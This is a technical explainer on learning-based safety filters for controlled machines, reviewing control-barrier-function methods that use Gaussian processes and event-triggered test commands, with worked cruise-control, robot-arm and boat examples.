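λ is −0.78 at 20 m/s and rises as the car accelerates, to −0.45 at 22 m/s and −0.11 at 23 m/s. At about 23.2 m/s, λ reaches the threshold and the car brakes with 2 kN again. The measurement from this second braking keeps λ at about −0.77 when the car reaches its target speed of 24 m/s. Without it, λ would have been +0.26 at that speed, and the controller would have had no braking force it could rely on once the gap became short.

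### Why the tests keep the filter feasible

Between measurements, λ changes continuously with the state, so it reaches −ε before it reaches zero. When it reaches −ε, the safe direction still exists, and a strong enough command along it satisfies the robust condition. The test is therefore as safe as any other command the filter would allow. The main difference from ordinary experiments on a machine, which may push it in any direction, is that the car tests its brakes by braking as it would in an emergency.

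The reading must then lower λ. A reading taken with a command of size r contains r times the effect of a unit command, plus the drift error and the noise. Dividing by r leaves the effect of the unit command plus an error that shrinks as r grows. A large enough test command can therefore make the uncertainty along the tested direction as small as the proof requires, though real actuators may not be able to deliver it.

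Castañeda and colleagues use this argument to prove that the filter stays feasible along the whole trajectory. Together with the error bound, this gives their main theorem, which states that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem holds for as long as the system has a unique trajectory. It isn't obvious that one exists, because the command can jump whenever a new reading changes the model. For a fixed dataset, Castañeda and colleagues show that the filter's command varies smoothly enough with the state when λ is negative. They then prove that a unique trajectory exists for some positive length of time, but the theorem gives no minimum.

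### What must hold at the start

The most demanding assumption is that λ is already negative at the initial state. With an empty dataset, λ equals β² times the prior variance of the command's effect, minus the square of the effect in the nominal model. If the car's nominal effect is 1.2 and β = 2, the prior standard deviation must be below 0.6. With β = 50, it must be below 0.024, so the designers would need to know the brake effect to within about 2%.

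Without data, a nominal model of zero cannot meet this assumption, because w is then zero and λ is positive. The algorithm can preserve the controller's information about a safe direction but cannot supply it. In the simulations with no prior data, that information must have come from the nominal model.

The car may still need to test its brakes later, even if λ is comfortably low at the start. New readings can reduce the estimated effect of the brakes, for example if the car is heavier than expected. The multiplier β also grows with the number of readings, which raises λ even if nothing else changes.

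The theorem makes four further assumptions, on top of those behind the error bound:

- The function h is a valid control barrier function for the real system.
- The command affects h' at every state, and the estimated effect w never becomes zero along the trajectory.
- After each test, the new estimate of w still has some component along the direction that the car has just tested.
- The nominal rates, the function α(h), the desired control law and the Gaussian process predictions are all twice continuously differentiable in the state.

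Designers can check the last of these by choosing suitable functions and kernels. The conditions on w are harder to check in advance because they concern estimates the controller has not yet made, but the error bound gives some reason for them. When λ is negative, the estimated effect along the safe direction exceeds its error allowance, so the true effect must have the predicted sign if the error bound holds. A precise measurement should confirm that effect. If the estimate dropped to zero after the test, that would suggest the error bound had failed.

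Castañeda and colleagues assume that h is a valid barrier function and treat the design of such functions as a separate problem. They note that closely related methods make the same assumption.

### Five controllers behind the same car

The main simulation uses the cruise-control model from the first section, with its lead vehicle at 14 m/s, target speed of 24 m/s and minimum gap of 1.8 seconds. The car starts 100 m behind the lead vehicle at 20 m/s. At its target speed it would reach the minimum gap in under six seconds, so the controller has little time to learn how the car brakes. The controller's nominal model has the wrong mass and rolling resistance.

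Castañeda and colleagues replace the driver's desired command with a soft requirement that the squared speed error, (v − 24)², should shrink. The filter may relax this requirement if it has to, but not the safety condition. They compare five controllers:

| Controller | Information at the start | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Nominal model | Periodic and event-triggered | Safe, with several test brakings |
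| Full algorithm with a prior dataset | Nominal model and informative data | Periodic; no event-triggered reading needed | Safe, with no test braking |
| Robust filter | Nominal model | Periodic only | Infeasible, then unsafe |
| Ordinary filter | Nominal model | None | Unsafe |
| Ordinary filter | True dynamics | None | Benchmark that uses the true safety condition |

The most informative comparison is between the full algorithm without prior data and the robust filter with periodic readings, which differ only in the event-triggered tests. While the road ahead is clear, the periodic readings record how the car behaves as it speeds up. When the safety condition becomes active and the car has to brake, λ soon turns positive and the filter finds no command. More frequent readings would probably not have solved this, because the commands would still have been aimed at reaching 24 m/s. The failure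 is similar to that of the throttle log, except that here the data are collected while the car is driving.

With the full algorithm, λ also comes close to zero several times as the car accelerates. Each time, the car brakes briefly, and the reading from that braking enlarges the region of speeds and gaps in which λ is negative. By the time the car nears the slower vehicle, this region covers the states where the car has to slow down. The safety condition is then active for part of the run, and the margin stays positive throughout.

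The ordinary filter failed with the nominal model, so the model error in this simulation is large enough to matter. The robust filter also failed, which shows that allowing for uncertainty is not enough if the controller does nothing to keep the uncertainty small in the direction it will need.

The comparison does not include a controller that taps the brakes on a fixed schedule, which would also collect braking data. We therefore cannot tell from the simulation whether computing λ saves many tests compared with a sensible schedule. The argument for λ is that it comes with a proof, whereas a schedule that works at one rate of acceleration could be too slow at another.

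### Braking on an empty road

The tests make the drive worse, as Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge. A single test can be mild, since the 2,000 kg car loses only 0.1 m/s if it brakes with 2 kN for a tenth of a second. But passengers would notice repeated braking for no visible reason. A driver close behind might also have to react, and the safe set in this simulation includes only the gap in front.

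Many of these tests may be unnecessary. The formula for λ contains the estimated effect of the command and its uncertainty, but not the margin h. With the same estimates, the car would therefore test its brakes at a gap of 1,000 m just as it would at 80 m, even if the vehicle ahead were about to leave the road. This is because the controller is designed to keep a safe direction available at all times. A controller that waited until the gap became short would make fewer tests, but it would need another way to guarantee that it had not waited too long to test safely.

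The simplest remedy is prior information, either a dataset or a better nominal model. The algorithm is still useful as a safeguard, because the car can reach states that the dataset does not cover. When that happens, the car starts testing again without any change to its program.

### Steering away to learn

In the second simulation, the vehicle's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading and speed. The two commands are a turning rate of up to 2 rad/s and an acceleration of up to 1 m/s², in either direction. The vehicle drives towards one of four target points, switching to another every 2.5 seconds, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 3 m in the middle.

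The nominal model leaves out skidding, drag and the slope of the ground. In the simulation, the vehicle moves twice as fast as the model predicts for a given speed reading and turns 1.5 times as fast for a given command. The slope adds an error that varies with position. A single unknown number, such as the mass, cannot describe this error, so the simulation also tests whether the Gaussian process can handle it.

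The barrier function uses a point some distance ahead of the vehicle, so a vehicle heading straight for the obstacle has to keep an extra distance from it, while one driving directly away does not. This extra distance is about 1.9 m at the lowest permitted speed and increases with speed. Turning changes the heading and braking reduces the extra distance, so both commands affect h'.

The ordinary filter with the nominal model let the vehicle leave the safe set. The full algorithm, again without prior data, kept it inside. When λ reached the threshold, the vehicle steered away from the obstacle and slowed down more than its task required. The test for this vehicle combines both commands in a mixture that the eigenvector determines at each state. Castañeda and colleagues compare only these two controllers here, so the simulation shows that the algorithm works with two commands but, unlike the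 car simulation, does not isolate the effect of the tests.

### Learning without testing

A controller can also learn online without choosing actions to gather data. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, estimate all of f and g from a stream of observed states, commands and rates of change. Like Castañeda and colleagues, they use a Gaussian process that keeps the prediction linear in the command, and they choose commands with a second-order cone program. They require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability under the current model.

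Dhiman and colleagues learn the drift and the effects of the commands jointly, because each observation mixes them and separate models would miss the links between them. A fully general joint model would require estimating a very large covariance matrix, so they split the covariance into one matrix for the state variables and another for the drift and the commands. The covariance keeps this structure after each update, and the method needs about as much computation as separate models would.

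The full model of f and g can serve more than one barrier function, while a learned Δ serves only the one that defines it. A designer who changes the required gap from 1.8 to 2 seconds can keep the same model of f and g, but would have to derive new values of Δ from the recorded motion. The full model also allows barrier functions on which the command acts only indirectly, such as the fixed minimum distance h = z − 40 from the first section. *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, the earlier conference paper by Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), already aimed to handle such functions, but its optimisation problem could be non-convex. The cone program in the longer paper avoids this problem.

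A computer cannot solve the program continuously, so it holds each command for a while. Dhiman and colleagues also give a self-triggering rule that calculates how long the controller can hold the current command and still meet the safety condition with the required probability. The rule sets the time of the next calculation, but the data collected still depend on the task. If the cruise control keeps accelerating, for example, the model learns about acceleration.

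Of the five controllers compared, the robust filter with periodic readings is the most similar to this approach. The methods differ, so its failure does not prove that Dhiman and colleagues' controller would fail behind the same car. But both depend on the task to produce the readings needed later for safety. In stop-and-go traffic, the car brakes often in ordinary driving, so passive learning may be enough. On an open motorway, it might drive for an hour without braking and then come up behind a slower vehicle.

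## Limiting the size and timing of test commands

The proof behind the braking tests puts no limit on how hard the car may have to brake in a test or how soon one test can follow another. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, object to both. The guarantee no longer applies if a test needs more force than the brakes can deliver, and a computer that works in fixed time steps cannot carry out tests that follow each other ever more closely.

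In control engineering, Zeno behaviour means infinitely many events in a finite time. A controller that waited one second before its first test, then halved the wait before each new test, would run infinitely many tests within two seconds. Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm may never do this, but their proof does not exclude it. Lederer and colleagues exclude it and also calculate in advance how strong a test has to be, but they assume more about the machine.

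### A known core and two unknown functions

They consider systems of the form

x' = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u),

where the matrix A and the vector b are known. The drift f and the input effect g are unknown, but each is now a single number at every state, and so is the command u. For the car, the known part says that the gap shrinks at the rate by which the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. The unknown part is the car's acceleration. Many mechanical systems fit this pattern, because position always changes at the rate given by velocity and only the forces are uncertain. The results extend to several commands if each one acts through its own separate channel.

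The most important assumption is that g(x) never falls below a known positive number, g_min. A car's designers could derive g_min from the heaviest permitted load and the weakest acceptable brakes. Without this lower bound, no finite test strength would always be enough, because the controller may need an enormous command to distinguish a tiny effect from zero.

The same assumption makes the barrier function easier to find. Castañeda and colleagues assume that h is valid for the real system, whereas Lederer and colleagues only need it to be valid for the known system x' = Ax + bu. As long as g is positive and commands have no limits, a suitable command u can produce any desired value of f + gu, so the real system can follow every motion that the known system can.

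### A ratio that must stay above 1

A Gaussian process gives predictions μ_f and μ_g for the two unknown functions, with standard deviations σ_f and σ_g. The controller checks whether

μ_g(x) / (β σ_g(x)) > 1.

The estimated input effect must therefore be larger than its error allowance. For a single command with a positive estimated effect, this is equivalent to a negative λ in Castañeda and colleagues' eigenvalue test.

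Lederer and colleagues then simplify the safety filter. They bound the errors in f and g separately, so the allowance for a command u grows in proportion to |u| instead of being the length of a vector. Take the 1,500 kg car from the first section, with a predicted brake effect of 1.2 m/s per kilonewton, an allowance of 0.3 and a known drift. Let F be the braking force, negative for a forward push. At a gap of 50 m, the condition is

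1.2F − 0.3|F| ≥ 6.6.

Only braking can satisfy this, so |F| equals F and the condition becomes 0.9F ≥ 6.6, or at least 7.3 kN of braking. At 80 m, the right side is −8.4, so every braking force satisfies the condition and only forward acceleration is limited. For a forward push, |F| equals −F, so the condition becomes 1.5F ≥ −8.4, which allows up to 5.6 kN. In both cases, the sign of the right side determines which slope to use, so a single linear inequality replaces the one with the absolute value. The filter is then a quadratic program again, with an explicit solution.

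If the allowance were 1.6, the ratio would be 0.75. The single inequality would then no longer work, because the permitted forces would have both a lower and an upper limit, as they did for the loaded car before its first test.

When there is only one command, two linear inequalities could replace the absolute value even if the ratio is below 1, so the computational saving comes mainly from separating the two error bounds. If commands have no limits, the ratio test ensures that some command always passes. It also makes the filter's command change gradually with the state, which lets Lederer and colleagues prove that the system has a unique trajectory for all time when the dataset is fixed. Castañeda and colleagues could prove this only for some positive length of time.

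However, separate bounds can be much more cautious. After the 100 readings at full throttle in the second section, the controller's estimate of the sum a + b has a standard deviation of 0.01, but its estimates of a and b each have a standard deviation of 0.71. With β = 2, a joint bound allows for an error of 0.02 at full throttle, while separate bounds allow for 2.8 because they don't account for the errors in a and b cancelling.

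### How strong a test has to be

A test must raise the ratio, and not every reading does. Lederer and colleagues point out that a reading at zero command, like one from the coasting car, leaves the estimate of g unchanged. This is exactly true only if the dataset contains no other kind of reading. If it already contains a reading at another command, a zero-command reading helps by showing how much of the earlier response was drift. In the regression example, the standard deviation of b is 0.71 after one reading at u = 1 and falls to 0.14 after another at u = 0. A controller that must rely on a single new reading still has to issue a nonzero command.

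The excitation filter sets the size of test commands. When the ratio gets too low, the controller computes the ordinary safety filter's command. If the size of that command is at least a threshold u_test, the controller uses it unchanged as the test. Otherwise, the controller issues a command of size u_test in the safe direction, which for the car means braking. A strong forward push can also count as a test because the model uses one function g for both pushing and braking. In a real car, a forward push would give no information about the brakes.

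To find the threshold, suppose the controller had no other data. Let s_f and s_g be the standard deviations of f and g before any readings, and s that of the measurement noise. One reading with command u lowers the variance of g at the same state to

s_g² (s_f² + s²) / (s_f² + s² + u² s_g²).

Earlier readings can only lower it further. If the error allowance βσ_g must fall to g_min/κ, where κ is a number above 1, solving for u gives

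u_test = (√(s_f² + s²) / s_g) · √(κ²β²s_g²/g_min² − 1).

The test must be stronger when the sensor is noisier or the drift is less certain. If the prior allowance βs_g is already below g_min/κ, the number under the second root is negative and the controller needs no test.

The value of κ depends on the ratio that the test must reach, which Lederer and colleagues write as 1 + ε + γ, where ε and γ are positive design constants. They set κ to the same number, but the proof needs 2 + ε + γ because the estimate of the effect can be lower than the true value by the whole remaining allowance. Since the true effect is at least g_min, an allowance of g_min/κ guarantees a ratio of only κ − 1. With their values ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the guaranteed ratio is 0.7, below the required 1.7. Their printed formula for the threshold is also missing s_g in the denominator. Both errors are easy to correct without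 changing the method.

For example, suppose the car's acceleration per kilonewton is at least 0.4 m/s², so its mass is at most 2,500 kg. Let s_g = 0.5, s_f = s = 0.1 and β = 2. With κ = 2.7, the threshold is 1.9 kN, a mild test for a car, and it would fall to 1.2 kN with κ = 1.7.

### How long the controller can wait

The constant γ also rules out Zeno behaviour. A test raises the ratio to at least 1 + ε + γ, and the next test occurs only when the ratio has fallen to 1 + ε. If the ratio can change by at most L per second as the car moves, at least γ/L seconds must pass between tests. With γ = 0.5 and L = 5, the gap is at least 0.1 seconds.

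A larger γ means fewer but stronger tests. Lederer and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of the first eight seconds of a drive, with 100 randomised runs for each value of γ. They also saw fewer tests with a kernel under which g varies slowly with the state, since each reading then remains useful over a wider range of speeds and gaps.

The argument so far applies to a controller that can adjust its command at every instant. A real computer holds each command for a time step T while the state keeps changing, so a command that only just satisfies the safety condition at the start of a step may violate it before the end. Lederer and colleagues therefore tighten the condition by φT, where φ is an upper bound on how quickly the condition's terms can change. If φ were 20 m/s per second and the step 0.01 s, the safety margin would be 0.2 m/s.

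Calculating φ requires a limit on the strength of commands, because a stronger command can move the state further within one step. The limit must be high enough to allow the test commands and any command that may be needed for safety. But φ grows with the square of the limit, so the computer must use shorter steps if very strong commands are allowed.

The fixed-step controller also has to test early, because it can check the ratio only once per step. It tests when the ratio reaches 1 + ε + γ instead of 1 + ε. If γ is at least L·T, the ratio cannot drop below 1 + ε before the next check. With L = 5 and T = 0.01 s, the ratio can fall by at most 0.05 in one step, so γ = 0.5 is ten times the minimum.

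### Nine readings a second

Lederer and colleagues simulated the same cruise-control task as Castañeda and colleagues, but made the effect of the input vary with speed, by a factor of up to three, and gave the model one reading before the start. The continuous-time controller kept the car in the safe set, and the car's speed and gap were nearly the same as with a controller given the exact dynamics. The gap settled at about 25.2 m, the minimum permitted at the lead vehicle's speed of 14 m/s. A comparison controller that updated its model periodically, without the excitation filter, became infeasible after about six seconds and then violated the safety limit.

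The successful controller took 116 readings, nearly all in the first 13 seconds, or about nine per second. Like Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm, it tested even when the vehicle ahead was far away. It stopped testing once the car had settled at its final speed and gap.

In the fixed-step version, with T = 0.01 s, the car also stayed safe, after 77 tests. It kept a larger distance, and it never reached its target speed even on the open road, because the tightened condition made the excitation filter brake. With steps of 0.0001 s, the difference from the continuous-time version almost disappeared, but the computer would have to solve the filter 10,000 times a second.

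The tests in this simulation are finite but large. If speed can vary over a range of 30 m/s and the gap over 100 m, the published settings give β ≈ 18, and the corrected formula then requires a test of about 6 kN with κ = 1.7, or nearly 10 kN with κ = 2.7. Even 6 kN would change the car's speed at a rate of 3.7 to 11 m/s², depending on how fast it was going. The fixed-step simulation allowed forces of up to 20 kN, enough to accelerate or brake the 1,650 kg car at 12 m/s² or more, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The formula gives the force a test needs, but a real car may be unable to produce it.

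The stated probability of 1 − δ also applies only to the interval between two model updates, because each update requires a new error bound. Over a drive of N intervals, adding up the risks gives a guarantee of 1 − Nδ, or zero if that number is negative. The simulation used δ = 0.01, so the guarantee is zero after 116 readings. Setting δ to 0.0001 would restore it to almost 99% and raise β by less than a tenth, since β² grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. For a drive of unlimited length, δ would have to shrink at every update, which makes β grow without limit.

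Besides g_min and the known linear part, the guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The ratio exceeds 1 at the start. If the model initially predicts g = 0, the controller needs at least one earlier reading.
- The functions f and g are plausible draws from the chosen Gaussian process, and the designers know how quickly they can vary.
- The controller measures the state exactly. Only the measured response may contain noise.
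- Wherever the command has little influence on the margin, the safety condition already holds with room to spare.

The simulation stretches the second assumption because the true input effect reached 4.5 times its prior standard deviation. Such a value is very unlikely under the chosen model, although the large β still covered it. Lederer and colleagues leave hardware experiments to future work.

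### Correcting the model without testing

A controller can avoid the statistical assumptions and the test commands if it can directly measure how fast the state is changing. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2021), in *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, run an approximate model alongside the real machine and give both the same commands. The controller continuously compares the states and rates of change of the two.

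It chooses a command that satisfies the safety condition for every combination of model state, state error and rate error within chosen limits. It then holds this command until one of three events occurs:

1. The state error reaches its limit.
2. The rate error reaches its limit.
3. The model's state leaves a small box around its value at the last event.

At each event, the controller resets the model's state to the measured one, corrects the drift by the measured rate error and solves a new quadratic program. The error limits don't have to be justified in advance, because the controller recalculates as soon as an error reaches its limit. Larger limits mean fewer calculations but more cautious commands.

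The method corrects the drift but not the modelled input effect. Xiao and colleagues say the input effect is harder to update because the correction would depend on a command the controller has not yet chosen. For the loaded car, correcting the drift can still be enough. With the wrong mass, the filter first commands 5.5 kN of braking at 50 m. If we ignore the extra caution for errors, the shortfall in the measured response lowers the drift estimate, and the next calculations give 6.9 kN and then 7.2 kN, approaching the required 7.3 kN. The corrections converge because the true brake effect is between zero and twice the modelled one. If it were more than twice the modelled effect, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

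This method measures the response to the present command but does not predict the response to a very different one, so it cannot warn the driver at 80 m that the brakes may be inadequate at 50 m. The safety theorem covers any command that satisfies the condition, but it does not show that such a command always exists. The theorem also assumes that commands keep the same sign from one event to the next, although the controller can handle a change of sign by using the opposite worst case. The designers must know how directly each command acts on each state variable.

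If the safety limit is a fixed distance to the vehicle ahead, the controller also needs measurements of higher derivatives, which are often noisy, but the method can account for known bounds on measurement error. *Event-Triggered Control for Safety-Critical Systems With Unknown Dynamics* (2023), the journal version, extends the approach to several agents in unknown environments.

### When the model update arrives late

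Lederer and colleagues' fixed-step controller relies on having an updated model immediately after each reading, but computing the update takes time. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (Dai, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) cites computation times of about 40 ms and 200 ms for two fast Gaussian process methods on an ordinary laptop. By comparison, a robot controller running at 1,000 Hz has 1 ms per cycle.

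The learning program cannot accept new information during a calculation. A prediction for the present state is ready one calculation later and stays in use until the next one replaces it, so it can be two calculations old. If each calculation takes 200 ms and a car is closing at 10 m/s, the gap may have shrunk by 4 m in that time.

Dai and colleagues use separate triggers for commands and learning. The controller sends a new command when the tracking error, the distance from the planned trajectory, reaches a bound calculated from the latest prediction. The learning trigger has to be checked earlier, before each calculation. The learning program adds a new reading only if the error could otherwise exceed its permitted bound during the coming delays, assuming the longest possible computation times. Dai and colleagues prove that a minimum time separates successive events of each kind, which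 rules out Zeno behaviour.

The test used a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, which had to follow a moving path for ten seconds. Prediction and model update each took up to 10 ms, and the dataset held at most 200 readings. The controller sent 1,251 of a possible 2,000 commands, and the learning program added 192 readings in 1,179 calculations. The tracking error was similar to that of a controller that sent every command and added every reading.

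These guarantees concern the tracking error, not a barrier condition. The method assumes that the input effect is known, so it has to learn only the drift. It can measure the drift under any command and therefore never needs a test. A controller that is uncertain about its brakes would have to finish updating its model before the old estimate became too uncertain to use. It could allow for the delay by testing at a higher ratio, but according to the formula for u_test, it would then have to brake harder.

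## Exploring only when no command can be certified safe

Castañeda and colleagues' algorithm and Lederer and colleagues' excitation filter both gather data on the commands that keep the system safe while the controller can still certify one. Both therefore need a model that already predicts a useful effect for some command. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, removed this requirement by exploring only when no command passes the safety filter. Until then, their controller follows the filter. When no command passes, it tries the one that might turn out best, measures the response, updates the model and checks the filter again.

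Alexandre Capone, Ryan Cosner, Aaron Ames and Sandra Hirche revised the algorithm and its proof in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. Many other methods rely on a backup controller when they can't certify any command as safe. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, combines a learning agent with a backup policy that acts as a shield. Capone and colleagues assume that no such policy is available.

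### A best case and a worst case for every command

The controller learns all of x', with one Gaussian process for each state variable. From these it predicts h', the margin's rate of change, and calculates an error allowance, L_h·β·σ. Here σ combines the standard deviations of all the state variables, and L_h is a known limit on how much h can change per unit change in the state. Subtracting the allowance from the prediction gives a pessimistic estimate, and adding it gives an optimistic one. As long as the error bound holds, the true rate lies between the two.

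The filter uses the pessimistic estimate. It picks the command closest to the desired one for which

pessimistic estimate ≥ −α(h) + ε/2,

where ε is a positive constant that provides a reserve. Once no command satisfies this with room to spare, the controller applies the command with the highest optimistic estimate for a short interval Δt.

This rule comes from research on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. An optimistic algorithm always plays the machine with the highest plausible payout. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) applies this idea to an unknown function described by a Gaussian process. In Capone and colleagues' method, the commands correspond to the machines and h' to the payout.

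For example, suppose a boat is drifting towards a pier and can run one of three thrusters at a time. Their effects are unrelated, and the filter requires a rate of at least −1 m/s.

| Thruster | Prediction (m/s) | Error allowance | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.1 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| B | −1.5 | 2 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −2 | 4 | −6 | 2 |

No thruster passes. Thruster A has the best prediction and the best pessimistic estimate, but even its optimistic estimate is below −1, so running it cannot solve the problem. The controller runs C instead. If the reading is −2.4 and the remaining allowance is 0.3, C's optimistic estimate falls to −2.1, and the controller runs B next. If B's reading is 0.2, with the same allowance, its pessimistic estimate is −0.1, so B passes and exploration ends after two tests.

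A filter could also deal with infeasibility by relaxing its condition. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) does this and penalizes the amount of relaxation. The method starts with no data but has a nominal linear model and controller. Its Gaussian process depends only on the state, so the allowance is the same for every command and the method does not favor uncertain ones. In the boat example, where the allowances differ, a large penalty would make the filter choose A every time.

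Unlike a gambler, the boat loses safety margin when it gathers information. While C is running, the margin shrinks at 2.4 m/s, faster than the safety condition allows, and the boat reaches a new state where the old readings may be less useful. A proof of safety therefore has to limit both the number of tests and the distance lost in each.

### Two tests from a zero model

The regression example from the second section is simple enough to work through in full. The margin changes at a + b·u, with true values a = 0 and b = −1, so full throttle (u = 1) shrinks it at 1 m/s and full braking (u = −1) widens it at the same rate. The model's initial estimates of a and b are both zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let β = 2, α(h) = 0.5h and ε = 1. The measurement noise is 0.1, but the readings happen to equal the true values. The driver holds the throttle fully open.

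Before any test, the prediction is zero for every command. The allowance is 2 m/s for coasting and 2.83 m/s for full throttle or full braking. The filter permits full throttle until the margin falls to 6.7 m, then progressively less throttle as the margin shrinks further. At 5 m, even coasting only just passes, so the controller has to explore.

Full braking and full throttle now have the same optimistic estimate, because the model has no information about which one helps. Suppose the solver picks full throttle. After a tenth of a second, the margin is 4.9 m and the controller has a reading of −1. The filter is feasible again, since a well-measured loss of about 1 m/s is acceptable at that distance. The driver can continue at almost full throttle until the margin is about 3.4 m, where the filter fails a second time.

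The optimistic estimate for full throttle is now −0.8, while the one for full braking is still 2.83. The controller brakes and measures +1. This raises the pessimistic estimate for full braking to 0.8, above the 0.5 that the filter requires at a margin of zero. From then on, full braking passes the filter at every margin, so the controller no longer needs to explore.

Because its condition includes the margin, this controller does not override the driver on an empty road, unlike the one that tests its brakes as a precaution. But this controller's tests are less gentle, because the optimistic estimate is a convex function of the command and is therefore highest at a limit of the permitted range. With a single command, every test is either full throttle or full braking.

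Capone and colleagues acknowledge that exploratory commands could strain a machine, but they consider it reasonable to expect each one to be acceptable because it is the safest command under an optimistic view. The example weakens this argument, since the command chosen this way was full throttle towards the obstacle.

### Why the tests come to an end

The proof assumes that at every state, some command makes the true rate h' at least −α(h) + ε. This is stronger than assuming a valid barrier function, which only guarantees a command with h' ≥ −α(h). The filter requires a margin of only ε/2.

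The controller tests a command only when the filter has failed, so the tested command's pessimistic estimate is at most −α(h) + ε/2. Its optimistic estimate is the highest of any command's, so it is at least the best true rate, which is at least −α(h) + ε. The two estimates are therefore at least ε/2 apart, so the controller never tests a command whose effect is already well known.

The supply of such poorly known commands is limited, and information gain measures the limit. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* defines it as the mutual information between the unknown function and the readings, which for a Gaussian process is

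½ log |I + K/s²|,

where the bars denote the determinant, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points and s is the noise. Let γ_N be the largest gain that any N readings could provide. It grows slowly, because later readings increasingly repeat what earlier ones have revealed. In the example, γ_N = log(1 + 100N), using natural logarithms. Ten readings can provide at most 6.9, a hundred 9.2 and a thousand 11.5.

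In the example, the controller tests a command only when its two estimates differ by at least 0.5. With β = 2, the standard deviation is then at least 0.125, so a reading with noise of 0.1 provides at least ½ log(1 + 1.25²) = 0.47 of information. Sixteen tests would provide at least 7.5, which exceeds the maximum of 7.4 that sixteen readings can provide. The controller therefore makes at most 15 tests, whatever the driver does.

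The theorem in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* covers systems whose response varies with the state. It gives a sufficient number of tests as any N for which

N > 32 β² L_h² Σγ / (ε² log(1 + 1/s²)),

where Σγ adds up the information limits for all the state variables. This formula is looser than the direct argument. It gives 285 tests for the example, which needed two. Once the controller has taken N readings, the filter is feasible everywhere in the safe set, so N limits the tests over the machine's whole life. The stated probability of at least 1 − δ also covers the whole run, because the error bound holds for every number of readings at once.

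For a general system, β also grows with γ_N, so the right side of the formula grows roughly with the square of γ_N. A finite N is guaranteed to exist only if this square grows more slowly than N. It does with the common squared-exponential kernel, because γ_N then grows like a power of log N. But that power rises with the number of state variables, so the calculated N can become enormous for a complicated machine. Capone and colleagues call their kernel-based bound potentially crude and suggest estimating the quantity it bounds by sampling states and commands.

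Bandit researchers use γ_N in a similar way to bound regret, the total payout lost by not always choosing the best option. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) reports that, for a fixed unknown function, the original analysis bounds regret by about γ_N·√N, up to logarithmic factors. A controller can't recover from early losses the way a gambler can when the average loss eventually becomes small, so its designer needs to know how much margin it could lose before the tests end.

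### Fitting the tests into the last metre

The ε/2 in the filter provides room for these losses. While the filter is feasible, the margin cannot fall further once α(h) has dropped to ε/2. In the example, this happens at a margin of 1 m, so ordinary driving leaves the last metre for exploration.

The designers must know an upper limit L_ẋ on how fast the state can change under any permitted command. During one test, α(h) can then fall by at most L_α·L_h·L_ẋ·Δt, where L_α is the steepest slope of α. All N tests fit into the reserve if

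Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_ẋ N).

The 2025 paper prints this condition as a lower limit on Δt and omits the factor of 2. But its proof requires the upper limit given here, which also fits its conclusion that faster sampling is likely to be safer.

In the example, the margin changes by at most 1 m/s, so the last metre lasts at least a second. Fitting 285 tests into that second requires a sampling interval below 3.5 ms, while 15 tests would allow about 67 ms. A real car has less time. If it can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² while closing at 10 m/s, the theorem has to allow for the margin changing at up to about 26 m/s, and the same 285 tests would require about 7,500 readings per second.

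The required sampling rate depends strongly on ε. Halving ε in the example raises N from 285 to 1,307 and halves the reserve, so the controller has to sample about nine times as fast. Capone and colleagues suggest restricting the permitted commands, which lowers L_ẋ and allows a longer interval between samples. But if the restriction also weakens the brakes, the best command achieves less and ε may have to shrink, which could cancel the benefit.

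The 2023 version has no such reserve in its filter. When the filter fails, the controller sets the sampling interval by dividing the remaining margin by the fastest possible rate of loss and by the number of tests it may need. With a margin of 1 m, a rate of 1 m/s and 285 tests, the interval is 3.5 ms, but with a margin of 1 cm it is only 0.035 ms. If the filter failed just before the limit, no computer could sample fast enough. The reserve introduced in 2025 lets designers fix the interval in advance, provided the machine starts with α(h) of at least ε, which is a margin of 2 m in the example.

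Capone and colleagues also describe a trigger based on distance instead of time. The controller would divide the remaining margin into N segments and take a reading whenever it entered a new one. A machine losing margin slowly would then need fewer readings per second.

The preprint also explains how to obtain the surplus ε. If a barrier function h is valid with α(h) = a·h, adding ε/a to h produces a function with the surplus. In the example, this moves the limit of the safe set outward by 2 m, so the designers have to set the original limit at least 2 m short of any real danger. The original function must also satisfy its condition in those extra 2 m, where the margin has to grow, so the machine still needs brakes strong enough to make that happen.

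### A car and a drone at 100,000 readings a second

Capone and colleagues tested the method on the cruise-control problem, again with a target speed of 24 m/s. The model predicted zero for both the drift and the input effect, and the sampling interval was 0.00001 seconds. The filter was often infeasible at first, but after about six seconds the controller had enough data to stop exploring. The margin stayed above zero throughout the 100-second run.

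In this simulation, however, the desired controller applies little force. It applies 10 units for every m/s below the target speed, or 40 units at 20 m/s. Rolling resistance at that speed is 400 units, so a car following only the desired command would slow down. In Castañeda and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the car was accelerating towards 24 m/s as it approached the slower vehicle. The new simulation shows that the controller can recover feasibility, but it is a weaker test of whether the filter can restrain a controller that keeps pushing towards the limit.

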